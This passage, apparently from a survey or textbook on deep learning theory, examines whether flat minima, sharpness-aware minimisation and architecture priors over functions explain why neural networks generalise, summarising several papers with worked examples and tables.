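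We can also rescale larger ReLU networks without changing their function. If we multiply the first layer's weights by some α > 1 and divide the second layer's by α, curvatures in the first layer shrink by a factor of α² and those in the second grow by α². Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are minima with the same function whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as we like. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

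Two other definitions of flatness fail differently:

- **The volume of the low-loss region.** In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever uv is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip gets narrower as v grows, but the part between v and 2v always has an area of about 0.14, so the whole strip has infinite area. Every minimum is then infinitely flat, and the measure can't rank them.
- **The highest loss within a fixed distance.** The setting (100, 0.01) is only 0.01 away from (100, 0), which computes the zero function and has a loss of 1/2. Within 0.01 of (1, 1), the loss never exceeds about 0.0001.

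Keskar and colleagues also used a version of their measure that searches only 100 random directions. Dinh and colleagues found no way to inflate this version by rescaling.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 box does better because its definition refers to outputs. In the uvx example, its volume is the same all along the fibre. But if a hidden unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one multiplies the volume of the box by 2⁹⁹. This shortens the description by 99 bits, although the function is the same.

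Curvature also depends on the coordinates. If f(x) = sx and the loss is (s − 1)²/2, the curvature at the minimum is 1. Replacing the parameter s with t, where s = t³, gives the same set of functions, but the curvature at the minimum, t = 1, is 9. Dinh and colleagues warned that measures defined on the function can have a similar problem. For instance, the slope of a network's output with respect to its input depends on the input's units, and dividing all pixel values by 255 makes the slope 255 times as large.

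The objection rules out treating raw curvature as a property of the function. But it does not explain away Keskar and colleagues' results, since ordinary training may rarely reach such rescaled minima.

### Four measures under three changes of weights

A repaired measure should keep its value when the weights move along a fibre. A simple repair passes this test in the uvx example. Multiply each weight's own curvature by the square of the weight and add the results:

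u²·v² + v²·u² = 2(uv)²

The result is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). It measures how the loss responds when a weight changes by, say, 1% rather than by 0.01. In description-length terms, it counts significant digits instead of decimal places.

**Adaptive sharpness** applies the same idea to the whole Hessian. It multiplies the entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|, then takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) or the largest eigenvalue.

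**Relative flatness**, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks at one layer, usually the last. If w_s is the row of weights leading to output s, and H_{s,s′} is the block of the Hessian for rows s and s′, it is

κ = Σ_{s,s′} ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_{s,s′})

Despite the name, a low κ means a flat minimum.

The **Fisher–Rao norm** is computed from the dot product of each example's loss gradient with the weights. This is the rate at which the example's loss changes when all the weights are scaled up by the same percentage. In a ReLU network with K weight matrices and no biases, scaling up every weight by 1% scales up the outputs by about K%. The norm then depends only on the outputs, the labels and K, so it is hardly a measure of sharpness in the usual sense.

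The comparison uses a network with two hidden units, no nonlinearity and all four weights equal to 1. It computes 2x, so it fits the single training example x = 1, y = 2 exactly. The table gives each measure before and after three changes that preserve the function. Rescaling uses a factor of 10. Rotating the hidden units by 45° makes the incoming and outgoing weight vectors both (√2, 0).

| Measure | Original | Both units rescaled | One unit rescaled | Units rotated |
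|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200.02 | 102.01 | 4 |
| Adaptive sharpness (trace) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Relative flatness, last layer | 4 | 4 | 102.01 | 4 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping two hidden units changes none of these sharpness measures. Adaptive sharpness suits ReLU networks, where rescaling can preserve the function but general rotations do not. It suits transformers less well, because rotating their residual stream can also preserve the function.

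In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) describe relative flatness, κ, as unaffected by rescaling individual units. This is true of the units that the chosen layer feeds into. But they compute κ at the last layer, where the only units that can be rescaled are the ones feeding into it, and rescaling just one of those changes κ.

The Fisher–Rao norm passes all three checks, but adding a layer that copies its input would change the norm, because K would increase. Networks with biases or skip connections (links that bypass layers) have no single K, so the usual formula is only an approximation for them.

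### Confidence as a hidden cause of flatness

A sharpness measure can also change when the function changes without affecting accuracy. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a two-class network that gives the correct label probability p, the curvature of this loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant therefore makes a network that already fits its training data look much flatter, without changing any predicted label.

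Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on relative flatness under neural collapse, a state late in training in which the last hidden layer maps all training examples of a class to nearly the same point. The bound shrinks exponentially as the last layer's weights grow. For ten classes whose points lie at distance 1 from their common centre, doubling the scale of those weights from 10 to 20 lowers the bound from about 1.5 to about 0.00009. Han and colleagues present this as the reason neural collapse and flatness occur together. It also means that a network can become flat just by assigning higher probability to its training labels.

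### Sharper networks with better test accuracy

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, ask whether relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm predict generalisation. They argue that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is, and that a good function may need to be complex.

In their simplest experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues used 100 points on two concentric circles, one circle per class, and trained 100 small networks for each of ten gap sizes between the circles. Both sharpness measures rose as the circles moved closer together. Every network still classified all the training and test points correctly, so the rise did not mean worse generalisation. They conclude that sharpness can indicate a tight boundary between classes rather than memorisation. Part of the rise may be due to lower confidence,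 because all the networks trained for 300 passes through the data and those with the harder task may have ended with less confident predictions.

They then trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with and without common regularisers, using ten seeds. For each seed, every version started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. The regularisers included augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training images, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The training accuracies below are the test accuracy plus the reported gap.

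| Dataset | Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.07 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 88.6% | 99% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 98% | 5.57 | 4,971 |
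| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 53.0% | 100% | 0.29 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight decay | 52.1% | 100% | 0.86 | 137 |
| CIFAR-100 | Augmentation and SAM | 70.5% | 99% | 4.18 | 4,197 |
| TinyImageNet | Plain | 50.3% | 100% | 0.48 | not computed |
| TinyImageNet | SAM | 53.7% | 100% | 0.43 | not computed |
| TinyImageNet | Weight decay and SAM | 53.9% | 100% | 0.74 | not computed |
| TinyImageNet | Augmentation and SAM | 52.0% | 69% | 25.19 | not computed |

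On CIFAR-10, the networks with the best test accuracy were more than a hundred times as sharp as the plainly trained ones by both measures. They were also more consistent across seeds, disagreeing on 6.9% of test images, compared with 28.2% for plain training. But sharper networks were not always more accurate. Weight decay on CIFAR-100 raised sharpness and slightly lowered accuracy, while SAM on TinyImageNet lowered the Fisher–Rao norm and raised accuracy.

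These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that flatter networks usually generalise better, but they are weaker evidence that good functions need sharp minima. The plain networks fitted their training images perfectly and had a training loss of about 0.0001, so they were almost certain of every training label. The networks trained with augmentation did not fit all their training images, and on TinyImageNet they fell far short. Much of the difference in both measures could therefore come from the plain networks' greater confidence.

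Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones, then computed the measures using the original labels. Relative flatness was 47 for networks that had memorised fully random labels, compared with 34 for networks trained on the true labels, which reached 90.8% test accuracy. The last layer's curvature under cross-entropy depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels, so a confident network looks flat whether it is right or wrong. The Fisher–Rao norm does use the labels, and it rose from 0.03 to 283, as expected for networks that are confidently wrong about the original labels.

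Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of function complexity and that the causal relation between training method, function and sharpness remains unresolved.

### Grokking and training away from flatness

Han and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation. They began with grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but starts to generalise only much later, and trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Relative flatness κ stayed high while the network only memorised, then fell sharply at about the time it began to generalise. The clustering associated with neural collapse started earlier, during memorisation.

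To get evidence beyond timing, they added a loss term that rewarded sharpness. With the reward applied throughout training, a ResNet reached about 60% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% at best without it. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 38% and 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered and κ fell, from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10. Suppressing neural collapse in a similar way did not reduce accuracy.

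This is better evidence than a correlation, because Han and colleagues intervened on the measure itself. Accuracy fell, so the reward must have changed the function and not just rescaled the weights, but we cannot tell which part of the change lowered accuracy. Han and colleagues note that the reward conflicts with cross-entropy and works only while the network's outputs are uncertain. It may have lowered accuracy simply by keeping those outputs uncertain. The recovery also involved switching on standard regularisation, which could have raised accuracy by itself.

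The networks trained with augmentation and SAM count directly against the claim of necessity, because they generalised best despite a very high κ. Han and colleagues' theory does require that inputs with similar internal features share a label and that the training features represent the whole distribution. They also concede that encouraging flatness does not improve generalisation much, and suggest that relative flatness may be more useful for diagnosis than as a training target.

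### What SAM changes

SAM was meant to solve this problem:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

At a minimum of the uvx example, the highest loss within a small distance ρ is about ρ²(u² + v²)/2. SAM's objective is therefore lower at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), although both give the same function. Part of SAM's effect may be to move weights along fibres, which doesn't change the function.

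It can also lower sharpness by raising confidence. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, investigated why SAM helps image classifiers but usually makes language models worse. They split the Hessian of the loss into two parts:

H = Σ Jᵀ (∂²ℓ/∂f²) J + Σ (∂ℓ/∂f) (∂²f/∂θ²)

Both sums average over the training examples, and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The "logit" part, on the left, shrinks when the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, whether or not the predictions are correct. The "functional" part, on the right, shrinks when the errors get smaller or the logits depend more linearly on the weights. In vision transformers, the two parts contributed comparably to the pressure that SAM exerts on the weights. In language models, nearly all of it came from the logit part.

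Singh and colleagues' alternative, Functional-SAM, uses the shifted weights to compute J but the original weights to compute the error, which removes most of the logit part. They also tried preconditioning, which scales the shift for each weight in the same way as the AdamW optimiser scales its steps. These are the results for a language model with 23.9 million weights:

| Method | Loss on held-out text | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
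|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW alone | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

Ordinary SAM found the flattest solution, as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but had the worst loss. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, preconditioned Functional-SAM reached a loss of 2.61, compared with 2.63 for AdamW, though each step needs twice as many gradient computations. The models saw each piece of text only once, which left little gap between training and test performance, so the gain probably reflects better learning in general.

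Singh and colleagues' functional part contains second derivatives with respect to the weights, so it is not a property of the function in the sense that Dinh and colleagues' objection requires. In the uvx example, it is zero at every minimum, so the whole difference in sharpness between 2 and 100.01 comes from the logit part and is unrelated to confidence. Functional-SAM therefore addresses overconfidence but not rescaling.

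Theory has not yet explained SAM's advantage either. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) proves that the expected generalisation gap is small for wide networks with one hidden layer trained by SAM. The theorem requires ρ to be very small and allows it to be zero, in which case SAM is ordinary gradient descent. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer SAM to gradient descent.

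### Sharpness together with the size of the outputs

If confidence distorts sharpness, it makes sense to measure both. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* pairs adaptive sharpness with a second quantity, such as the norm of the weights or the "function norm". The function norm is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit. It depends only on the function and is close to a direct measure of confidence.

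The paper considers every pair of trained networks in which one is lower on both quantities, and counts how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. A measure with no predictive value would be wrong about half the time. The table gives error rates for two versions of adaptive sharpness. One uses the Hessian trace, which describes infinitesimal changes, and the other uses random changes of around half of each weight's size.

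| Networks | Size of weight changes | Error rate with weight norm | Error rate with function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, CIFAR-10 | Infinitesimal | 49.5% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, CIFAR-10 | Large | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Four architectures pooled | Infinitesimal | 65.6% | 4.1% |
| Four architectures pooled | Large | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without normalisation layers, CIFAR-100 | Infinitesimal | 51.0% | 27.7% |
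| WideResNet without normalisation layers, CIFAR-100 | Large | 40.0% | 31.3% |

When the function norm was included, the choice of sharpness measure made little difference to the error rate, which suggests that the function norm accounted for much of the predictive power. Sharpness still contributed. For ResNet-18 with normalisation layers, a linear fit on the function norm and infinitesimal sharpness explained 48% of the variation in the gap, and replacing infinitesimal sharpness with sharpness measured over large weight changes raised this to 95%. Curvature exactly at the minimum, the focus of most of the debate, seems to be less informative than how the loss behaves some distance away.

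The paper defines the gap as test loss minus training loss, and a network that is very confident when it is wrong has a high test loss even if it is rarely wrong. Some of the function norm's success may therefore come from predicting overconfidence on test images, and the norm might predict test accuracy less well. None of the sixteen pairs of measures worked well for the WideResNet without normalisation layers.

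## Estimating which functions an architecture favours before training

A sharpness measure describes the surroundings of one trained network. Another approach looks at the whole of parameter space. If we draw a network's weights at random and do not train it, how likely is it to compute a given function f? This probability, P(f), is called the prior over functions:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution of the random weights, usually the one used to initialise training, and 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space that the fibre of f fills, weighted by p(θ). Rescaling a trained network's weights without changing its function leaves P(f) unchanged, because P(f) is the same for all weights that compute f. The weighting also makes the total volume 1, which avoids the infinite volumes that made every minimum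 of the uvx network equally flat. P(f) depends on p(θ) as well as on the architecture.

A network with numerical outputs has almost no chance of matching a particular function exactly, so researchers usually study classifiers and define a function by the labels it gives to a finite set of inputs.

A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if xa + yb + z > 0 and 0 otherwise, where a and b are the inputs and x, y and z are the weights. There are 16 ways to label the four possible inputs, so an unbiased prior would give each a probability of 6.25%. If the weights are independent standard normal variables, the probabilities are:

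| Function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 2 | 27.7% |
| One input, or its negation | 4 | 4.8% |
| a OR b, and its negation | 2 | 4.2% |
| a AND NOT b, b AND NOT a, and their negations | 4 | 3.5% |
| a AND b, and its negation | 2 | 1.5% |
| Exactly one of a and b (XOR), and its negation | 2 | 0 |

More than half of all random draws of the weights give a constant function. The formulas for AND and OR are equally short, but OR is nearly three times as probable. This is because the inputs are written as 0 and 1, and the two functions would be equally probable if the inputs were −1 and 1. No choice of weights computes XOR, so its probability is zero.

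### Counting functions and the Gaussian-process approximation

For larger networks, the most direct method is to draw many weight settings, record how each one labels a set of inputs, and count how often each labelling appears. With N draws, this cannot estimate probabilities much below 1/N. It works only for small sets of inputs, and only if the prior is strongly biased, since otherwise almost no labelling would appear twice.

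A second method applies to wide networks. The output of a network is a sum with one term per unit in the last hidden layer. With random weights and many units, the central limit theorem makes this sum approximately normal. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs on any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, so the network is a Gaussian process. The covariance between the outputs on any two inputs is given by a kernel k(x, x′), which one can compute from the architecture and the variance of the weights. The probability of a labelling is the probability that the signs of a draw from this distribution match the labels at every input.

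If the outputs for two inputs have correlation ρ, the inputs get the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% for ρ = 0 and 86% for ρ = 0.9. An architecture therefore favours functions that give similar images the same label if its kernel makes the outputs for those images highly correlated.

No such formula exists for thousands of inputs, so researchers approximate the probability numerically. Valle Pérez checked the Gaussian process against direct counting on ten images of handwritten digits, using ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units, and the frequencies agreed closely. On 1,000 inputs, where counting is impossible, two numerical approximations gave log-probabilities within about 10% of each other. But if ln P is about −500, a 10% error changes the probability by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the method can only separate functions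 whose probabilities differ by more than that.

### Random networks with seven Boolean inputs

Valle Pérez used direct counting on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output. The inputs can take 2^7 = 128 combinations of values, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible Boolean functions. The network can express almost all of them.

In up to 10^10 random draws, some functions appeared again and again. When ranked by frequency, they closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has probability

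P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7r)

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, so P(f) is estimated to span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^−10. Two features of the curve support the extrapolation: it has no adjustable parameters, and its height depends on the total number of functions. But the unseen functions could share the remaining probability differently without changing the measured part of the curve.

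Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect, partly because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number also multiplies its output by a positive number, which doesn't change the labels it predicts.

To test whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez wrote the 128 outputs of each function as a string of zeros and ones and computed its Lempel–Ziv complexity. This measure, which comes from file compression, roughly counts the new patterns that appear when reading the string from left to right. A string of zeros scores very low and a string of coin flips scores high. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how easily changes to the input change the output.

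A similar pattern held for a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labellings with a higher probability, as estimated by the Gaussian process, had fewer images close to a decision boundary (the border between two predicted classes). This test used only 250 random weight settings.

### Why probable functions have short descriptions

An argument from algorithmic information theory suggests why common functions should be simple. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. Suppose that f has probability 1/1,024. A standard code that gives shorter codewords to more probable functions can describe f in about log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A program that contains the architecture and the distribution of the weights can work out the probabilities, reconstruct the code and decode those 10 bits. The shortest description of f is therefore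 no longer than 10 bits plus the length c of that program. In general,

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and so P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

No algorithm can compute K for every function, so in practice researchers use a substitute such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. They also allow for two constants, a and b, that depend on the architecture but not on the function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The bound implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones have short descriptions. It does not prove that networks are biased, because a prior that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez acknowledges this, and the evidence for bias comes from the counts.

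The bound also sets no minimum probability for simple functions. A companion result shows that a randomly drawn function will usually have a probability close to the bound, but this is consistent with some simple functions almost never being drawn.

The constant also weakens the bound in small systems. Listing its 128 outputs fully describes a function of seven Boolean inputs. The program for the architecture could easily take more than 128 bits, in which case the bound rules out nothing. For the seven-input network, the fit to the measured frequencies is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

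### When the preference for simple functions is too weak

If most networks have a similar bias, it is hard to tell whether that bias or something else makes them generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by drawing the initial weights of ten-layer networks with a standard deviation σ_w between 1 and 8. The networks used tanh units, whose outputs level off when their summed inputs are large. With large weights, such networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This chaos weakens the preference for simple functions.

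The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs until they classified all 64 correctly, then tested on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half, and choosing among them at random gives chance performance on the rest. Networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ_w = 8 on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones. The functions learned with σ_w = 1 were typically simpler than the target, while those learned with σ_w = 8 were typically more complex.

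The prior with σ_w = 8 is still heavily biased. Its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. It fails because simple functions are so rare. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if P(f) falls as 2^(−aK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a = 1, the two factors cancel and random networks are equally likely to have any complexity. If a = 0.8, each function of complexity 20 is 2^80 times as probable as each function of complexity 120, but there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120. A random network is then about a million times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20. The measured distributions follow this pattern. They are nearly flat across complexities for σ_w = 1 and tilt strongly towards complex functions for σ_w = 8.

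Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above some maximum complexity. With 100 training inputs, the error of a learner that chose at random among the remaining solutions increased linearly as they raised the maximum above the target's complexity. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed, because their prior made complex solutions very unlikely.

A preference for simple functions can also be too strong. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that efficient learning requires a prior that follows Zipf's law. A flatter prior always leaves some error, while a steeper one causes the learner to underfit many target functions.

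The preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes similar experiments with images. The networks reached 100% training accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and the number of layers, both of which make the network more chaotic. Replacing some of the digits' training labels with wrong ones reduced the advantage of the networks with the stronger bias.

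Larger initial weights also change the steps that SGD takes, so the worse results at σ_w = 8 may not come from the prior. However, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained Boolean networks quite well from the prior and the data alone. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. For ε = 10% and m = 64, this chance is about 0.1%. Their result does not settle whether SGD follows P(f) more generally.

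### A bound on test error that ignores the number of weights

The prior also leads to a guarantee of the kind that classical theory could not give for large networks. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit the whole training set, which is the sum of P(f) over every function that fits. Suppose we choose a function at random from those that fit, in proportion to P(f). For a two-class problem with m training examples, Valle Pérez derives the following bound on its expected error ε from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies randomised predictors. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

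−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 examples (m = 10,000) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(2m/δ) = ln 400,000 ≈ 12.9. If ln(1/P(U)) = 1,000, the right-hand side is 1,012.9/9,999 ≈ 0.101, so the error is at most 1 − e^(−0.101), or about 9.6%.

Under an unbiased prior, every labelling of the 10,000 examples, including random ones, has probability 2^(−10,000), so ln(1/P(U)) ≈ 6,931 and the bound is about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

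We can write P(U) as a product of 10,000 factors, one per example. Each factor is the probability that a random network gets that example right, given that it fits all the earlier ones. If the product is e^(−1,000), the factors have a geometric mean of e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, so networks that fit the examples so far tend to get the next one right about nine times in ten.

Valle Pérez computed the bound for three image datasets, each reduced to two classes and 10,000 training images:

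| Network and dataset | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the datasets correctly and rise with the fraction of training labels that are random, but they are loose. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a bound of 48.5% corresponds to ln(1/P(U)) of about 6,600, not far below the 6,931 of an unbiased prior. The true labels are only slightly more probable per image than random ones, though over 10,000 images the difference compounds to a factor of more than 10^100.

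The figures are also not strict guarantees for trained networks. The theorem covers functions drawn in proportion to P(f), so applying it to SGD assumes that SGD selects functions in roughly the same way. The values of P(U) came from the Gaussian process and a numerical approximation that seems to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bounds too low.

Valle Pérez also aims to explain only why large networks generalise at all, and says that most practical techniques change accuracy by a few percentage points. Some have a larger effect, such as the random rotations and crops in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments.

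### The prior compared with flatness

A related bound covers a single function that fits the training data:

ε(f) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

Here P(f) is the probability of the function's labels on the training and test inputs together, and ε(f) is its error on those inputs. The bound on a function's error is smaller when log P(f) is larger, so log P(f) might be useful for predicting how well a network will generalise.

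*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) compared this predictor with flatness. On the seven-input Boolean network, the two agreed fairly well. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, the more probable ones had flatter minima, and the constant function was the most probable and the flattest.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, log P(f) predicted test error more reliably than flatness did. Rescaling the weights changed flatness by an arbitrary amount, although further training soon returned it to a typical value. Flatness also changed a good deal as training continued, and it correlated much less well with test error under some variants of SGD, including the widely used Adam optimiser. Log P(f) still predicted test error in these cases.

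Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating flatness as an imperfect local measure of volume. A function that fills a large part of parameter space tends to have flat surroundings on average, but a particular solution may lie in a sharp region. P(f) has another advantage, relevant to the earlier results on confidence: it depends only on the predicted labels, so greater confidence in those labels does not improve a network's score. However, estimating P(f) takes a lot of computation and requires the test inputs (but not their labels).

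### Simple functions that networks rarely compute

High probability implies a short description, but the reverse does not hold. For example, XOR is very simple but has a probability of zero in the table above. With more inputs, XOR becomes parity, which is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. A one-line program computes parity for any number of inputs.

Parity looks much more complex by other measures. Disjunctive normal form writes a Boolean function as an OR of several ANDs. Parity of seven inputs needs 64 ANDs of seven terms each, the most that any seven-input function needs. Mingard studies simplified networks whose structure corresponds exactly to such formulas. In these networks, P(f) falls exponentially with the length of the shortest formula, and functions that need long formulas are not learnable. This complexity measure comes from the architecture and differs from program length.

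Another common measure is sensitivity, the sum over all inputs of the probability that flipping that one input changes the output. It is 0 for a constant function, 1.875 for a majority vote among five inputs, and 5 for the parity of five inputs.

Transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when the training inputs contain errors. They computed labels from clean strings of bits, then flipped each bit with some probability before training. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older sequence architecture with less of this bias. At modest error rates, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs on a majority vote among 5 of 20 or 40 bits. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 out of 20 bits more often than LSTMs did.

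They usually failed on random functions of a few bits, even when their accuracy on corrupted inputs was nearly as high as possible. Parity and majority votes over an odd number of bits are special cases in which the original function is also the best predictor from corrupted inputs. For most functions, the best predictor is no more sensitive than the original. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped. Even if all three are 1 in the corrupted input, the chance that they were all 1 originally is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best prediction is always 0.

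In that example, any learner that minimises errors on the corrupted data would return the constant function, so the failure does not require a preference for simplicity. The preference affects the result when the original function and a simpler one fit the corrupted data almost equally well. The experiments used trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about P(f).

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. Transformers coped better with noise but struggled with parities of many bits, even with plenty of data. Fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights, used more regularisation and trained at a lower learning rate. These differences could also explain the results, which Paren attributes to a stronger simplicity bias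 in transformers. On the largest datasets, the transformers' training accuracy stayed low, so they had failed to fit the data within the available steps.

### Which measure of simplicity to use

Researchers have proposed many definitions of a simple function. Besides those above, Paren lists the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, low frequency, and how easily one can read the answer from an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. Quite different measures succeeded in Valle Pérez's experiments, which supports this but also means that the experiments cannot show which measure matters.

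Most of these definitions are hard to apply to large networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose one that works on any network with continuous inputs, or with discrete inputs that it first converts to continuous ones. They take two data points, compute the network's outputs at points along the line between them, and fit a polynomial to the results:

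c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + … + c_K T_K

T_k is a standard polynomial of degree k (a Chebyshev polynomial), and higher degrees oscillate more. The normalised effective degree is the average degree, weighted by the size of the coefficients:

Σ |c_k|·k / Σ |c_k|

For example, 3T₀ + 2T₁ is a straight line with an effective degree of 2/5 = 0.4. Adding a small wiggle, 0.5T₆, raises the effective degree to 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Averaging the effective degree over many pairs of data points gives a score for the network that depends only on the function it computes.

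They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings. Effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap, stronger than either of the two sharpness measures they tested. For each measure, they reported the variant that did best. One variant of effective degree omits the division by Σ|c_k|, so it doubles when all the outputs double and may partly measure confidence. Adding a penalty on effective degree to the training loss also improved generalisation on images, text and reinforcement learning. This makes it more likely that the measure captures something useful, but it describes trained networks and does not show which functions their priors favour.

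Even with an agreed measure, the function that a learner favours depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The cost of a predictor p is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that result from its imperfect predictions. Suppose that a shortcut, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it, takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per label. A rule based on the bird itself takes 1,100 bits and costs 0.05. The shortcut is cheaper below 4,000 examples and the better rule is cheaper above.

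More data can also worsen generalisation. With enough examples, a network may favour a complicated cue that predicts the training labels slightly better but fails elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two misleading cues, a simple colour and a complicated watermark. The features that trained networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order that the theory predicted. A preference for simplicity made the networks less likely to rely on the watermark but more likely to rely on the colour.

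### Whether the prior is an Occam's razor

Mingard and colleagues describe the prior as a built-in Occam's razor, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. They also suggest a link to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction in which each hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with the length of its shortest program.

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that this link explains anything. Changing the programming language alters program length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large for any particular function. Solomonoff's method eventually predicts every computable pattern because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, whether or not those weights are described as a preference for simplicity. Neural networks cannot have the same guarantee, because they are computable and no computable method can have it.

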